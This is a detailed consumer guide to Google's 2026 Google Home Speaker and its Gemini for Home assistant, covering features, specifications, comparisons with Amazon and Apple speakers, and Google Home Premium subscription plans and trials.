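# The 2026 Google Home Speaker and its Gemini assistant

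## What Google launched and what changed from Google Assistant

The Google Home Speaker is a small, round smart speaker that Google began selling on June 25, 2026, for $99.99 in the United States. It is the company's first new smart speaker since the Nest Audio in September 2020, and the first it designed for Gemini, its family of AI models.

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. People talk to it from across the room to play music, set a timer, ask about the weather or switch on a lamp. Amazon sold the first commercial one, the Echo, in 2014. Google followed with the original Google Home in 2016, and Apple with the HomePod in 2018. Users start a request to Google's speakers with a wake phrase, "Hey Google" or "OK Google".

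The voice assistant is the software that interprets and responds to requests, and the speaker is the hardware that provides its microphones, sound and network connection. The distinction matters to buyers because Google can change or replace the assistant on a speaker years after it was sold, while the hardware stays the same. Google is now replacing Google Assistant, which has run on its speakers since 2016, with Gemini for Home. Google Assistant will stop working on home devices on August 2, 2027, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Because the software can change, a complaint about the assistant from June 2026 may no longer hold in December, even on the same speaker.

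The product names are easy to confuse. "Google Home" was the name of the 2016 speaker and is now the name of the phone app that controls the household's devices. The Google Home Speaker is the 2026 product. Gemini for Home is the assistant, and it works separately from the Gemini app on phones.

### Two kinds of assistant

Older voice assistants rely on commands that their designers wrote in advance. The software transcribes the speech, looks for a known pattern, such as "turn off" followed by the name of a room or device, and runs the matching action. Designers can store many phrasings for one command, but a request that fits none of them fails.

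A large language model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language. An assistant that uses one doesn't need a stored pattern for each sentence, because the model uses the whole request and information about the devices in the home to infer which actions would satisfy the request.

*Meet the new Google Home Speaker, built for Gemini* (Chen and Alexander, 2026) advertises the speaker with the request "Turn off all the lights except for my bedside lamp." A pattern-matching assistant finds "turn off" and "all the lights", but it can't interpret the rest of the sentence if its designers wrote no pattern for exceptions. It may reply that it cannot help, or it may turn off every light, including the lamp. A language model handles "except" as it would in any other English sentence, so it turns off every light but the lamp. The designers of the older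 assistant could have added a pattern for "except", but they would also have needed patterns for other phrasings, such as "everything but the lamp" and "leave the lamp on". *Gemini for Home*, Google's October 2025 account of the new assistant, describes requests with exceptions as something users had long asked for.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving and Personalized Smart Homes via Tailored Small Language Models* (2025), a paper by researchers outside Google, also reported that assistants such as Google Assistant and Amazon's Alexa usually struggle with commands that are complex or don't state the user's intention.

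*MiCU* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares rule matching with language models on commands from Xiaomi Home, a Chinese smart home platform with more than 100 million monthly users. In one example, a user asks for "Bright mode" on a desk lamp that has no such mode. A rule searches for a mode with that name, while a language model can infer that the user wants more light. The evaluation used about 9,000 commands from user logs, each labelled by hand with the correct action. A traditional rule-matching method chose the correct action for 66% of the commands. DeepSeek-R1, a very large general-purpose language model, reached 73%. MiCU, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on 50,000 examples of household commands, reached 95%.

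On those figures, replacing the rules with a general language model gained about seven percentage points, and the model trained on household commands gained far more. This is only indirect evidence about Gemini, because Xiaomi's customers use different devices in a different language. Google says it has optimised Gemini for the home, but its launch posts give no accuracy figures.

Flexibility can also make an assistant less predictable. A fixed pattern produces the same action every time. A household that only ever says "turn on the kitchen light" has little to gain from an assistant that understands commands containing "except", and is worse off if the light comes on later than it used to or sometimes not at all. eWeek's *Google Gemini Home Speaker Launches June 25 as $99.99 Smart-Home AI Hub* (2026) identified Google's challenge as making Gemini more conversational without making routine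 commands less predictable.

### From announcement to sale

Google announced the assistant before it gave any details of the speaker. Anish Kattukaran, chief product officer for Google Home and Nest, introduced it on August 20, 2025, in *Gemini for Home* (Kattukaran, 2025), as the eventual replacement for Google Assistant on existing speakers and displays, with a free version and a paid one. Google also teased a new speaker at a product event that month, according to Thurrott's *Google's New Home Speaker May Finally Get a Release Date Next Week*. On October 1, in *Our newest Google Home devices are built for Gemini*, Noronha (2025) gave the speaker's price, named 19 countries and promised a launch in spring 2026.

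Google released the assistant before the new speaker, on speakers people already owned. Households could opt in before the general release, a stage Google calls early access. According to Google's help page *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*, early access began on October 28, 2025, in the United States and in English. By June 2026 Google had extended it to 20 countries. Kattukaran told customers that month that more than 3.5 million of them had opted in, Thurrott reported. The number is better evidence of curiosity than of satisfaction because it only counts people who signed up.

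Google opened pre-orders for the speaker on June 17, 2026, and sales began on June 25, a few days after the northern spring ended. Engadget's *Google Home Speaker review* found nothing in the hardware to explain the wait of almost nine months. Kattukaran told The Verge, in comments reported by eWeek, that Google had spent the time on software. He said the company had fixed more than 2,500 reported problems, shipped more than 50 features and improvements, and cut the delay on smart home and basic media commands by up to 40%.

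The assistant remained in early access when the speaker went on sale. On December 3, 2026, *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) still described it as an early-access product on every speaker Google has made. Anyone who bought the Google Home Speaker in its first five months therefore got finished hardware with software that Google had not yet declared ready for general release.

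### Prices, colours and the two speakers it replaced

The US price stayed at $99.99 from the October announcement to the launch. The price was AU$199 in Australia and NZ$219 in New Zealand, with the same June 25 sale date (Charlston, 2026, *Simplify your routine with the new Google Home Speaker*).

American buyers can choose Porcelain (off-white), Hazel (dark grey), Jade (light green) or Berry (pinkish red), while buyers elsewhere get only Porcelain and Hazel. Noronha's October announcement listed all four without this restriction, so readers of older coverage may expect every colour to be available everywhere. The list of launch countries may also have changed. TechRepublic's *Google Launches $99 Gemini-Powered Home Speaker* (2026) repeated a list from the news site 9to5Google that omits Germany but otherwise matches the 19 countries Google named the previous October. It is unclear whether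 Google changed its plans or someone copied the list incorrectly, so German buyers would do well to check Google's own store.

On the day pre-orders opened, Google confirmed that it had stopped making two older speakers, the Nest Mini and the Nest Audio, according to Android Authority's *Google confirms* (2026). The Nest Mini was a 2019 update of the 2017 Home Mini. SoundGuys' *Google's new Home Speaker quietly replaces two Nest favorites* (2026) listed the Mini at $49 and the Audio at $99. The new speaker costs the same as the Audio did, but the price of Google's cheapest speaker has about doubled.

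In practice the price increase is often larger, because buyers could get a Nest Mini for $35 (9to5Google, 2026) and the new speaker costs nearly three times as much. For people who put an assistant in every room, four Nest Minis cost $196 at full price, while four Google Home Speakers cost $400. Leftover and second-hand Minis will stay on the market for some time, but for the first time in nearly a decade, Google has no cheap speaker in production.

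Besides criticising the price, 9to5Google's newsletter argued that the new speaker does not really replace either of the old ones. The Nest Mini had a built-in screw mount and fitted in places where the taller, rounder new speaker will not. The Nest Audio was larger and built more for music, and Engadget's reviewer thought the new speaker sounded worse than the Audio but clearly better than the Mini. The new speaker has replaced both in Google's catalogue, but someone with a Mini mounted on the kitchen wall has no direct successor to buy. The newsletter speculated that Google would add a new small speaker later.

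### What Google means by "built for Gemini"

Google justified the change partly by criticizing its own earlier work. Google (2025) wrote that the smart home of the past decade had felt "transactional, not conversational" because people could issue simple commands but the system seldom considered context. It said the new products were meant to create a home that "truly takes care of the people inside it". According to Android Authority, Kattukaran said the company could either keep applying "band-aid" fixes to decade-old Assistant technology or build afresh on Gemini. He acknowledged that many existing users would have been content with the fixes.

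"Built for Gemini" covers several features of the speaker itself. Noronha wrote of "custom processing to handle Gemini's advanced AI", which Google says makes exchanges faster and more fluid. A light ring around the base glows in different ways to show whether the assistant is listening, working on a request or responding. Chen and Alexander added that the microphone processing adapts to the surroundings so the assistant can make out speech better.

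Most of what Google advertised under the phrase, however, belongs to the assistant. Chen and Alexander promised that users would no longer have to memorise set phrases. A user can put several commands into one sentence, such as asking for dimmer lights in the kitchen, quiet music and a 20-minute timer. They can also correct a command partway through, for example by asking for the coffee maker to be turned off and then saying they meant on. Some questions take more than one step to answer. To forecast the weather for a team's next baseball game, the assistant must first find out when and where the game is.

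According to Google, a user making a shopping list with Google Assistant looked up a recipe and then dictated the items one by one. With Gemini for Home, the user can ask for the ingredients for Pad Thai, and the assistant works out what they are, asks about dietary restrictions or portions if it needs to, and adds the ingredients to the list. Users can also ask for an egg timer without knowing how long an egg takes to cook, or ask for a song by describing the film it comes from.

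Google also promised that the assistant would keep track of a conversation. In its example, a user with a blocked dishwasher asks what to check first, then says the filter looks good and asks what comes next, without mentioning the dishwasher again. The user still begins the second question with "Hey Google", but a free setting called Continued Conversation makes repeating the phrase unnecessary by keeping the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer.

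These are all Google's own examples. They show what Google wants the assistant to do, but not how often it succeeds in a house with thirty devices and a television on. Engadget's reviewer, who gave the speaker 8 out of 10, thought the larger question was whether Gemini for Home is good enough to run a smart home.

A household can try most of this without the new speaker. Google promised Gemini for Home for every speaker and display it had made in the past decade, and by December 2026 Grush found it available on all of Google's own speakers. Three older models cannot run Gemini Live, the mode for open-ended spoken conversation. The new speaker's main distinction is that it is meant to run the assistant better, which is a narrower selling point than the advertising suggests.

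Users can control devices, play media, set timers, keep lists and ask general questions for free on any compatible speaker. Gemini Live, spoken searches of camera recordings and the daily camera summary called Home Brief require a Google Home Premium subscription, which starts at $10 a month in the United States.

In Google's Australian and New Zealand announcement, Charlston marked the assistant's "advanced natural language understanding and reasoning", the ability that is supposed to set it apart from Google Assistant, as "requires Google Home Premium". The American announcement doesn't include this condition, and in October 2025 Google wrote that the more conversational "Hey Google" assistant was included with the device. Google's help page also lists the basic features as free, with no exceptions by country. The difference seems more likely to come from loose wording than from a separate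 rule for two countries, but buyers there would do well to check what works without a subscription before relying on the bedside-lamp request.

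## Choosing the hardware: older Google speakers, Amazon and Apple

A buyer who already owns a Google speaker should first check how much of Gemini for Home it can run. Google offers the full assistant, including Gemini Live for subscribers, on six older speakers and displays. Several other models run most of its features but not Gemini Live.

| Gemini for Home with Gemini Live | Gemini for Home without Gemini Live |
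|---|---|
| Google Home Speaker (2026) | Google Home (2016) |
| Nest Audio | Google Home Max |
| Nest Mini (second generation) | Nest Wifi point |
| Google Home Mini (first generation) | Speakers from other companies |
| Nest Hub (first and second generation) | |
| Nest Hub Max | |

A speaker's size and original price are poor guides to whether it can run Gemini Live. The small Home Mini from 2017 can, but the much larger Home Max can't, and neither can the Nest Wifi point, a Wi-Fi extender with a speaker inside. The difference matters only to people who plan to subscribe.

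Owners of older Google speakers can try Gemini on them before buying a Google Home Speaker, but the switch applies to the whole home, and Google provides no way to return to Google Assistant. They may also have to request early access in the Google Home app and wait for an invitation, whereas adding the new speaker makes a household eligible to opt in.

The new speaker would still be worth buying for the assistant if Gemini worked better on it than on older Google speakers, but there is little evidence that it does. Tuohy's review for The Verge, *Google built a great smart speaker, but Gemini isn't ready for it* (2026), found the experience mostly the same on the Nest Audio, the second-generation Nest Hub and the Nest Hub Max. She had expected the new speaker to be noticeably quicker, but it responded no faster than the Nest Audio. Android Central's *I upgraded to the new Google Home Speaker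 for the AI* found it faster for lights and weather than most of the other Google speakers in the reviewer's house, but oddly slow to set a timer.

In its *Google Home Speaker Speaker Review* (2026), RTINGS, which tests consumer electronics in its own laboratory, credited the new speaker with deeper Gemini integration than the older ones. As an example, it said the Nest Mini isn't compatible with Google's Nest cameras. Google's help page suggests otherwise. It lists the Nest Mini among the speakers with the complete assistant, and it ties spoken camera searches to the subscription plan without mentioning the speaker model. Nest Mini owners thinking of upgrading for the cameras may want to check this first.

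### What the specifications are for

Google publishes a full specification for the Google Home Speaker. The table compares it with the specifications of the two speakers the Home Speaker replaced. Those come from retail listings by Myer, an Australian department store, for the Nest Audio and Enersave Solutions' *Google Nest Mini Gen 2* for the Nest Mini.

| | Google Home Speaker | Nest Audio | Nest Mini (second generation) |
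|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | One 58 mm full-range | 75 mm woofer and 19 mm tweeter | One 40 mm |
| Processor | Four cores, 2.0 GHz | Four cores, 1.8 GHz | Four cores, 1.4 GHz |
| Microphones | Three | Three | Three |
| Wi-Fi | Wi-Fi 6 | Wi-Fi 5 | Wi-Fi 5 |
| Bluetooth | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Thread border router | Yes | No | No |
| Height | 86 mm | 175 mm | 42 mm |
| Weight | 0.4 kg | 1.2 kg | 0.18 kg |

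The processor includes a neural processing unit, which runs AI models efficiently. Tuohy says it handles background noise so that the speaker can pick out a voice. The older speakers also have machine-learning hardware, so this improves on an existing feature.

The speaker has one gigabyte of memory and four gigabytes of storage. That is enough for its operating system and small speech-processing models, but far too little for a large language model. A model with a billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about a gigabyte even at one byte per parameter, and large models have many times more parameters. The heavy computation needed to interpret an unusual request therefore has to happen on Google's servers, which helps explain how a speaker from 2017 can offer the same assistant as one from 2026.

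The new speaker has three far-field microphones, designed to pick up speech from across a room. The older speakers also have three, but RTINGS found that the new one recognised commands better than the Nest Audio, Nest Mini or Home Max. In Tuohy's tests, it picked up her voice from across the room and over loud music. She rated it more responsive than Apple's first HomePod mini and slightly less responsive than Amazon's Echo Dot Max. Better microphones are probably the most useful improvement for someone whose current speaker often misses the wake phrase, but they can't help when the assistant hears a request correctly and handles it badly.

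Wi-Fi 6 handles many devices on one network better than Wi-Fi 5 does. Streaming music needs little bandwidth, so a household with a reliable connection is unlikely to notice much difference.

Stuff notes that a phone or tablet can play through the speaker over Bluetooth, even if the phone isn't on the same Wi-Fi network. According to Thurrott, users start pairing by asking Gemini, and the speaker keeps its smart home functions while it plays. SoundGuys reports that the speaker supports only SBC, the basic method of compressing Bluetooth audio. It has no socket for a cable from a record player or computer.

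The power cable is 1.5 metres long and permanently attached to the speaker, which HotHardware's *Google Home Speaker (2026) Review* counted as a drawback. Owners can replace the 30-watt adapter, but they can't simply swap a damaged cable or fit a longer one. The speaker has no battery, so it has to sit within reach of a socket.

### Matter and Thread

Matter is a standard that lets the same lamp, lock or sensor work with Google's, Amazon's and Apple's systems. It defines how devices exchange commands, which can travel over Wi-Fi or Thread, a low-power wireless network that suits battery-powered devices. The Google Home Speaker is a Matter hub, so users can use it to add Matter devices to Google Home and control them.

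Thread devices can't join a Wi-Fi network. They relay messages to one another until the messages reach a border router, a device with both a Thread radio and a connection to the home network. When someone asks the assistant to turn on a Thread lamp, the command travels over the home network to the border router, which forwards it over Thread to the lamp. Without a border router, the assistant can't control the lamp.

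The Google Home Speaker is the first of Google's audio speakers that can act as a Thread border router, according to Tuohy. SoundGuys listed playing sound from a television as the only thing the new speaker can do that the Nest Audio can't, but it left out Thread. Engadget's reviewer considered Thread reason enough to upgrade from a Nest Audio for people whose devices use it. One border router can serve many devices, so a household needs at most one such speaker, and none if another hub or router in the home is already a border router. Matter devices that connect over Wi-Fi don't need a border router.

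The speaker uses version 1.3 of Thread. Google told Tuohy that it was working on support for version 1.4, which makes it easier for border routers from different manufacturers to work together. This matters mainly in homes that mix brands, such as those with both Google and Apple speakers.

### How it sounds

A speaker must move a lot of air to produce low notes, and a driver with a larger surface moves more. Google advertises a driver twice as large and bass 2.5 times as strong, but SoundGuys noted that the comparison is with the Nest Mini. The Google Home Speaker's 58 mm driver has 2.1 times the area of the Nest Mini's 40 mm driver, which is consistent with the size claim. It has about 40% less area than the Nest Audio's 75 mm woofer, and it must also produce the high notes that the Nest Audio sends to a separate tweeter.

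Reviewers who listened to the speakers agreed. Engadget no longer had a Nest Mini and made that comparison from memory, but the difference in size makes its conclusion safe. Its reviewer thought the new speaker could fill a small or medium-sized room. Tuohy also preferred the Nest Audio, saying the new speaker's bass was thinner. SoundGuys was harsher and advised Nest Audio owners to keep what they have.

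RTINGS published its laboratory review on August 27, 2026, and rated the speaker "passable" for music. The speaker produced little low bass, which weakens kick drums, and reduced some of the treble, which dulls cymbals. The middle range, where most of the human voice lies, was mostly well balanced. The Nest Audio sounded more balanced before any adjustment and played slightly louder. Owners of the new speaker can adjust bass and treble in the app, but no setting will make its 58 mm driver play as low as a larger one.

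The new speaker did better than the Nest Audio on directivity, the measure of how much the sound changes as a listener moves around the speaker. RTINGS called its directivity excellent, and in the middle of a kitchen it sounds much the same from the sink as from the table. RTINGS preferred it to the Nest Audio for most uses, partly for this reason and partly for its microphones and Gemini integration. The reviewers who thought the Nest Audio sounded better were judging only the music.

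RTINGS also found that a single Google Home Speaker mixes stereo down to mono. A stereo recording has separate left and right channels, which can make a guitar seem to come from one side of the room, and combining them removes that effect. This hardly matters for podcasts, news and most background music.

RTINGS reported that the speaker "can't get very loud" and considered it a poor choice for films in larger rooms. Android Authority's reviewer found it really loud, filling a bedroom and audible down the hall at half volume, though he noticed some distortion from about 70% volume upwards. They probably used different standards, since RTINGS tests many kinds of speaker and the reviewer was judging a small one at home. His experience is the more useful guide for a bedroom or kitchen, but the laboratory result and the distortion matter more for playing music at a party.

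A second speaker adds stereo and solves much of the loudness problem. Tuohy had two review units and found the stereo pair a significant upgrade. At 80% volume, a Taylor Swift song was clear and loud enough to fill the house. The pair still lacked bass. In "La Noche de Anoche", by Bad Bunny and Rosalía, the vocals soared but the expected boom was "more like a bump". Two speakers cost $200, so they compete with larger single speakers.

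### Using it with a television

A Google TV Streamer is a small box that plays films and programmes from the internet on a television. Chen and Alexander advertise that owners can pair one or two Google Home Speakers with it for spatial surround sound, which seems to come from around the listener. The speakers support Dolby Atmos, a format that records where each sound should appear to come from, and can also convert ordinary soundtracks. With only two speakers, though, processing has to simulate every sound that should come from behind or above.

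In Tuohy's test, the sound stayed in time with the picture and never dropped out. YouTube videos and *Game of Thrones* sounded good, but the commentators at a World Cup match sounded as if they were in a tin can, and she went back to her much more expensive Sonos system. She expected a pair of the Google speakers to improve on a television's built-in speakers. BGR's *Google Home Speaker Review* found the speaker good for music but not good enough for watching films.

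The Google Home Speakers play only audio from the Streamer, so the sound moves away from them when owners switch to a games console or cable box on another HDMI input. A household that watches most of its television through a cable box would get little from this setup.

Google doesn't offer this pairing on the Nest Audio. SoundGuys asked what hardware made it possible and reported that the difference was only in software. In the statement SoundGuys printed, Google said more vaguely that it had designed the new speaker to have its "latest, most advanced software capabilities". If SoundGuys understood correctly, Google could later bring the feature to older speakers, but it hasn't promised to.

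### Amazon's Echo Dot Max

Amazon's closest competitor to the Google Home Speaker is the Echo Dot Max, which Dell's *Amazon Echo Dot Max Bluetooth Smart Speaker* lists at $99.99, the same price as Google's speaker. Amazon built it for Alexa+, the version of its assistant that uses large language models. Apple's HomePod mini 2, released on October 30, 2026, costs 50% more.

| | Google Home Speaker | Amazon Echo Dot Max | Apple HomePod mini 2 |
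|---|---|---|---|
| US price | $99.99 | $99.99 | $149 |
| New assistant | Gemini for Home, in early access | Alexa+ | Siri AI, not available at launch |
| Cost of the new assistant | Free; Gemini Live and other extras from $10 a month | Included with Prime, otherwise $19.99 a month | Free update; higher usage limits will cost extra |
| Drivers | One 58 mm full-range | 64 mm woofer and 20 mm tweeter | One full-range driver and two passive radiators |
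| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Wi-Fi 6, Bluetooth 5.4 | Wi-Fi 6E, Bluetooth 5.3 | Wi-Fi 6E, Bluetooth 6 |
| Smart home standards | Matter, Thread | Matter, Thread, Zigbee | Matter, Thread, HomeKit |
| Television sound | One or two, with a Google TV Streamer | With compatible Fire TV sticks | Two or four, with an Apple TV 4K |

Amazon charges for its new assistant, Alexa+, while Google charges only for extras. Amazon includes Alexa+ with Prime, its delivery and video membership, and Best Buy lists it at $19.99 a month for customers without Prime. Those who don't want to pay can keep using the original Alexa. The Dell and Best Buy figures come from shop listings, so it's worth confirming them with Amazon before ordering.

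Alexa+ has no extra cost for a household that already pays for Prime. Without Prime, it costs about $240 a year. A Google Home Speaker costs $100 in the first year with the free assistant, or about $160 with the cheaper Google plan, assuming that the buyer gets the full six-month trial and then pays monthly.

The Echo Dot Max has a separate woofer and tweeter, according to Tom's Guide's *Amazon Echo Dot Max review*, and Tuohy heard slightly more bass and a fuller sound from it than from Google's speaker. Engadget's reviewer rated the two as comparable, and one of Tuohy's colleagues preferred Google's. Opinions are so divided that the difference is too small to decide a purchase. Like Google's speaker, a single Echo Dot Max plays in mono and two can form a stereo pair, according to 91mobiles' *Amazon Echo Dot Max review*.

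Amazon supports more kinds of smart home device. Besides Matter and Thread, the Echo Dot Max supports Zigbee, an older low-power network that many bulbs and sensors use. A Zigbee bulb can connect directly to the Echo Dot Max, but it needs a separate hub to work with the Google Home Speaker. The Echo Dot Max also has a set of sensors that Amazon calls Omnisense, which uses sound, ultrasound, Wi-Fi and other signals and can help run automations.

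After five days with Gemini for Home on the new speaker, Tuohy judged Alexa+ slightly better. She found that it was faster, remembered earlier parts of a conversation better and had better smart home controls. Gemini was better at working out what she meant from an indirect remark, such as that she was cooking and didn't want to get too hot, and she preferred its voices. She also noted that Google's system had no adverts, while Amazon had introduced them on its Echo Show displays.

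Tuohy counted setting up routines by voice as another advantage for Alexa+, because Google didn't offer it. But Engadget's reviewer could start an automation by voice with Gemini, though he had to correct some details in the app. Both wrote around the launch, and Google has changed its software since, so this comparison is more dated than the hardware comparisons.

### Apple's HomePod mini 2

Apple raised the price of the first HomePod mini from $99 to $129 in June 2026 and replaced it in October with a second generation at $149, according to MacRumors' *HomePod mini 2*. Comparisons from Google's launch in June therefore cover the older, cheaper model.

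Engadget found Google's speaker significantly louder than the first HomePod mini, with stronger bass, while Tuohy thought Apple's was quieter but cleaner and ranked it ahead. Neither comparison shows how Google's speaker compares with the HomePod mini 2. The new model keeps the same basic layout of one driver and two passive radiators, which are unpowered surfaces that move with the air inside the speaker and strengthen the bass, but it has a faster chip, the S10, which adjusts the sound as the music plays. MacRumors reported on November 4, 2026, that a few early reviews found the sound better than the first model's.

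Siri AI, the conversational assistant that Apple leads with in its marketing, was missing when the speaker went on sale. Apple promised it as a free software update but gave no date. According to KNTS's iGeeksBlog article *HomePod mini 2*, the owner of the home will need an iPhone or iPad that supports Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, and Siri AI will start in English in eight countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. The article also says that some features that run on Apple's servers will have daily limits, and that Apple has said people will later be able to pay for more.

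Apple's speaker requires an iPhone or iPad even without Siri AI, which rules it out for a household that has only Android phones. Google's app runs on both iPhones and Android phones. Once the owner has turned Siri AI on, guests and housemates with older phones will be able to ask it general questions.

Apple's speaker is a Thread border router and a Matter controller, and it works with accessories made for HomeKit, Apple's smart home system. It also has temperature and humidity sensors, so an owner doesn't need to buy a separate thermometer to have a fan switch on when the bedroom gets too warm. Google lists no such sensors for its speaker.

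The newest Apple TV 4K now works with up to four speakers, in matching front and rear pairs. Speakers behind the sofa should produce more convincing surround sound than two at the front, but four HomePod minis and the $299 Apple TV together cost $895.

### Three buyers

Someone who has a Nest Audio in the living room and mostly plays music and controls a few Wi-Fi lamps should keep it. It runs the complete assistant and has fuller sound than the new speaker, whose only advantages for this owner are better microphones, more even sound around the room and a smaller size. The new speaker is worth buying if the owner has Thread devices but no border router, or wants sound from a Google TV Streamer. Even then, it makes sense to put the new speaker beside the television or in another room and leave the Nest Audio where it is.

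An owner with four Nest Minis has more to gain, but how much depends on the room. The new speaker's larger driver is a clear improvement where people sit and listen, but adds little in a hallway where the Mini only announces timers and turns off lights. Replacing only the living room Mini costs $100, and the new speaker can also act as the border router for Thread devices elsewhere in the home. The old Mini can move to another room, and the wall-mounted one in the kitchen can stay where it is.

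First-time buyers should give more weight to the phones, devices and memberships they already have than to the small differences in sound. A person with an Android phone, no Prime membership and a few Matter or Wi-Fi devices gets the most from the Google Home Speaker, because its new assistant costs nothing beyond the purchase price. The Echo Dot Max is the better choice for a Prime member with many Zigbee bulbs. The HomePod mini 2 is worth considering for an iPhone owner with HomeKit accessories, but only if it is worth $149 with the current Siri, since Apple hasn't said when the new one will arrive. For people who want music and no assistant, SoundGuys advised buying an ordinary Bluetooth speaker, which can sound better for less than $100.

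## Choosing between the free assistant and the two paid plans

Google Home Premium, the optional subscription for the speaker, has a Standard plan and a more expensive Advanced plan. Most of what it adds involves Nest cameras and doorbells, so a household without them gets much less for its money. One subscription covers all the compatible Google devices in a home, so extra speakers don't raise the price.

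### What each plan includes

According to Google's help page, both paid plans include Gemini Live, but only the more expensive plan, Advanced, includes Home Brief and camera search, which lets users ask the speaker whether a parcel came. In Google's launch post, Chen and Alexander listed all three features together under Google Home Premium, as if the cheaper plan covered them. The Next Web's *Google’s first speaker in six years is really a $10-a-month Gemini subscription* put all three behind a $10 plan and described the $20 plan only as the one with continuous camera recording.

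The table combines the help page with Google's US store page, which gives the details for cameras.

| | No subscription | Standard | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| US price | Free | $10 a month or $100 a year | $20 a month or $200 a year |
| Device control, music, timers, lists, general questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continued Conversation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini Live | No | Yes | Yes |
| Creating an automation by describing it | No | Yes | Yes |
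| Alerts when a speaker hears breaking glass or a smoke alarm (US) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recorded camera events | 3 or 6 hours, depending on the model | 30 days | 60 days |
| Familiar-face alerts | No | Yes | Yes |
| Continuous camera recording | No | No | 10 days, on compatible models |
| Detailed descriptions of camera events | No | No | Yes |
| Searching camera recordings by voice | No | No | Yes |
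| Home Brief | No | No | Yes |

Best Buy Canada's product page, *Google Home Speaker*, says that people who don't subscribe will have "a more basic version of Gemini for Home", but doesn't explain what that version lacks. This adds to the doubt that Charlston's wording raised about the free assistant.

One test suggests that the free version does understand more complicated requests. Gizmodo's *Gemini Didn’t Make My Old-Ass Smart Speaker Feel Any Less Dumb* tried it on an old Home Mini during early access. Gemini turned off every light except one, which Google Assistant couldn't do. The reviewer had to say "all the lights in my household", because Gemini took "all the lights" to mean those in his bedroom.

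Subscribers can describe an automation in ordinary words and have Gemini build it, a feature Google calls Help me create. According to the store page, users can type the description into the Google Home app, for example to have lights make an empty house look occupied at night. Engadget's reviewer instead began by talking to the speaker, to set up an automation that would run his vacuum cleaner and start a playlist every morning. Anyone without a subscription can still build automations for free by choosing the trigger and actions in the app.

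In the United States, both plans also include two safety features that work without a camera. A speaker can listen for breaking glass and for smoke or carbon monoxide alarms, then alert the owner's phone. Thurrott's reviewer listed alarm detection among the sensors missing from the new speaker, but the store page includes it, presumably because the microphones can pick up the sound of an alarm. Subscribers can also call for emergency help from the Google Home app.

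Without a subscription, Google's current cameras and doorbells send alerts when they detect motion, a person, an animal or a vehicle, and let owners watch live video. The doorbells also report packages. Free recordings are much more limited. The newest wired models save previews of up to 10 seconds and keep them for six hours. Several older models save longer clips but keep them for only three hours. Someone who gets home at six in the evening may find that the recording of a nine o'clock morning delivery is gone.

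Standard keeps such clips for 30 days and can name familiar faces in its alerts, although not on Nest cameras in Illinois. Advanced keeps the clips for 60 days and adds 10 days of continuous recording, which helps when a camera fails to register an event. Continuous recording doesn't work on the battery-powered doorbell, even if it is wired in. Advanced also makes the alerts more specific, so in Google's example "Person detected" becomes "Alex holding flowers". Everything Advanced adds depends on cameras, so a speaker owner without one gets nothing more than Standard offers.

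### The trial has shrunk from six months to 30 days

People who bought the speaker in its first three months could try Standard for six months. According to Google's US information sheet (2026), the trial began the day the owner activated the speaker, and the offer ended on September 30, 2026. Charlston's terms for Australia and New Zealand required customers to buy and activate the speaker by that date. The offer was for adults with no existing subscription or trial, and a home could have only one trial at a time.

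The first of those trials are about to end. Someone who activated a speaker on June 25 has Standard until about December 25, and the last eligible buyers have it until the end of March 2027.

A December buyer should expect 30 free days at most, not the six months mentioned in reviews from the summer. Google's US store page offers a 30-day trial to newly registered households. Best Buy's Canadian page offers 30 days of Standard to new subscribers who buy the speaker by the end of 2028. Google's Japanese store introduced the same offer in mid-October, with the same closing date, according to 石井 (2026), in *6分の1。Google ストア「Google Home スピーカー」新購入特典提供*. The matching dates suggest that Google has adopted these terms in many countries, but American buyers should still check the terms on the day they order.

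Google's rules allow each home only one general 30-day trial, so a household that already used its trial with a doorbell may not get another with the speaker. Owners can choose when to start the trial, so anyone planning to add a camera would do better to install it first. If they don't subscribe when the trial ends, Google deletes any recordings they haven't saved.

The speaker's trial covers only Standard. A household that wants to try Home Brief or camera search can buy a month of Advanced for $20 before paying $200 for a year.

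Under Google's terms for the speaker, the subscription expires after the trial unless the customer renews it with a valid payment method. By contrast, *Google Home Speaker Upgrade Forces You Into a Trial Premium Plan*, on the consumer website Mouse Print, reports that setting up Gemini for Home on an older speaker put the writer in a 30-day trial that would become a paid subscription unless cancelled in time. The final screen had an "acknowledge" button but no way to decline.

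Google replied that nobody has to subscribe to use a speaker, and that the writer had already gone past a screen with an option to skip the trial. The screenshot it sent as evidence showed a different offer, with a six-month trial. Mouse Print asked for the complete screens from the 30-day offer and got no answer. The account is a good reason to read each setup screen before tapping, though it doesn't prove that Google gave customers no choice. After setup, owners can check under Subscriptions in the Google Home app's settings whether they have a trial and when billing starts.

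### Prices in December 2026

Google still charges what it did when it introduced the plans in 2025. It announced Standard at $10 a month and Advanced at $20, and *Google Home Premium could soon add a new ‘Lite’ subscription* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) gave the same starting prices on December 2. Android Authority noted that in August 2025 Google had already raised the price of Nest Aware, the camera subscription that Premium replaced. Standard costs £8 a month in the United Kingdom, C$13 in Canada and A$15 in Australia.

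Google may add a cheaper plan. Schenck and AssembleDebug found the word "Lite" next to "Standard" and "Advanced" in the code of a new version of the Google Home app. "Lite" could be the name of a third paid plan or a new label for households with no subscription. Google has announced neither, and it is not publicly known what a Lite plan would include.

Kellen (2026), in *Here's 20% Off the New Google Home Speaker*, reported a Black Friday price of $79.99 for the speaker on November 24 at every shop that stocked it, but gave no end date. A buyer who still finds that price can subtract $20 from each total below.

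Some people already have Google Home Premium through another subscription. Google sells three AI plans, called AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Anish Kattukaran (2025) explained in a question-and-answer post for customers that AI Pro includes Standard and AI Ultra includes Advanced. AI Pro subscribers can upgrade to Advanced for another $10 a month. Thurrott's review confirmed in 2026 that the two more expensive plans still included Premium. Neither source mentions AI Plus, so it is safest to assume that its subscribers have to pay separately for Premium.

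AI Pro includes the Standard plan, but subscribers have to activate it themselves. Anyone paying for both could therefore be spending $10 a month unnecessarily.

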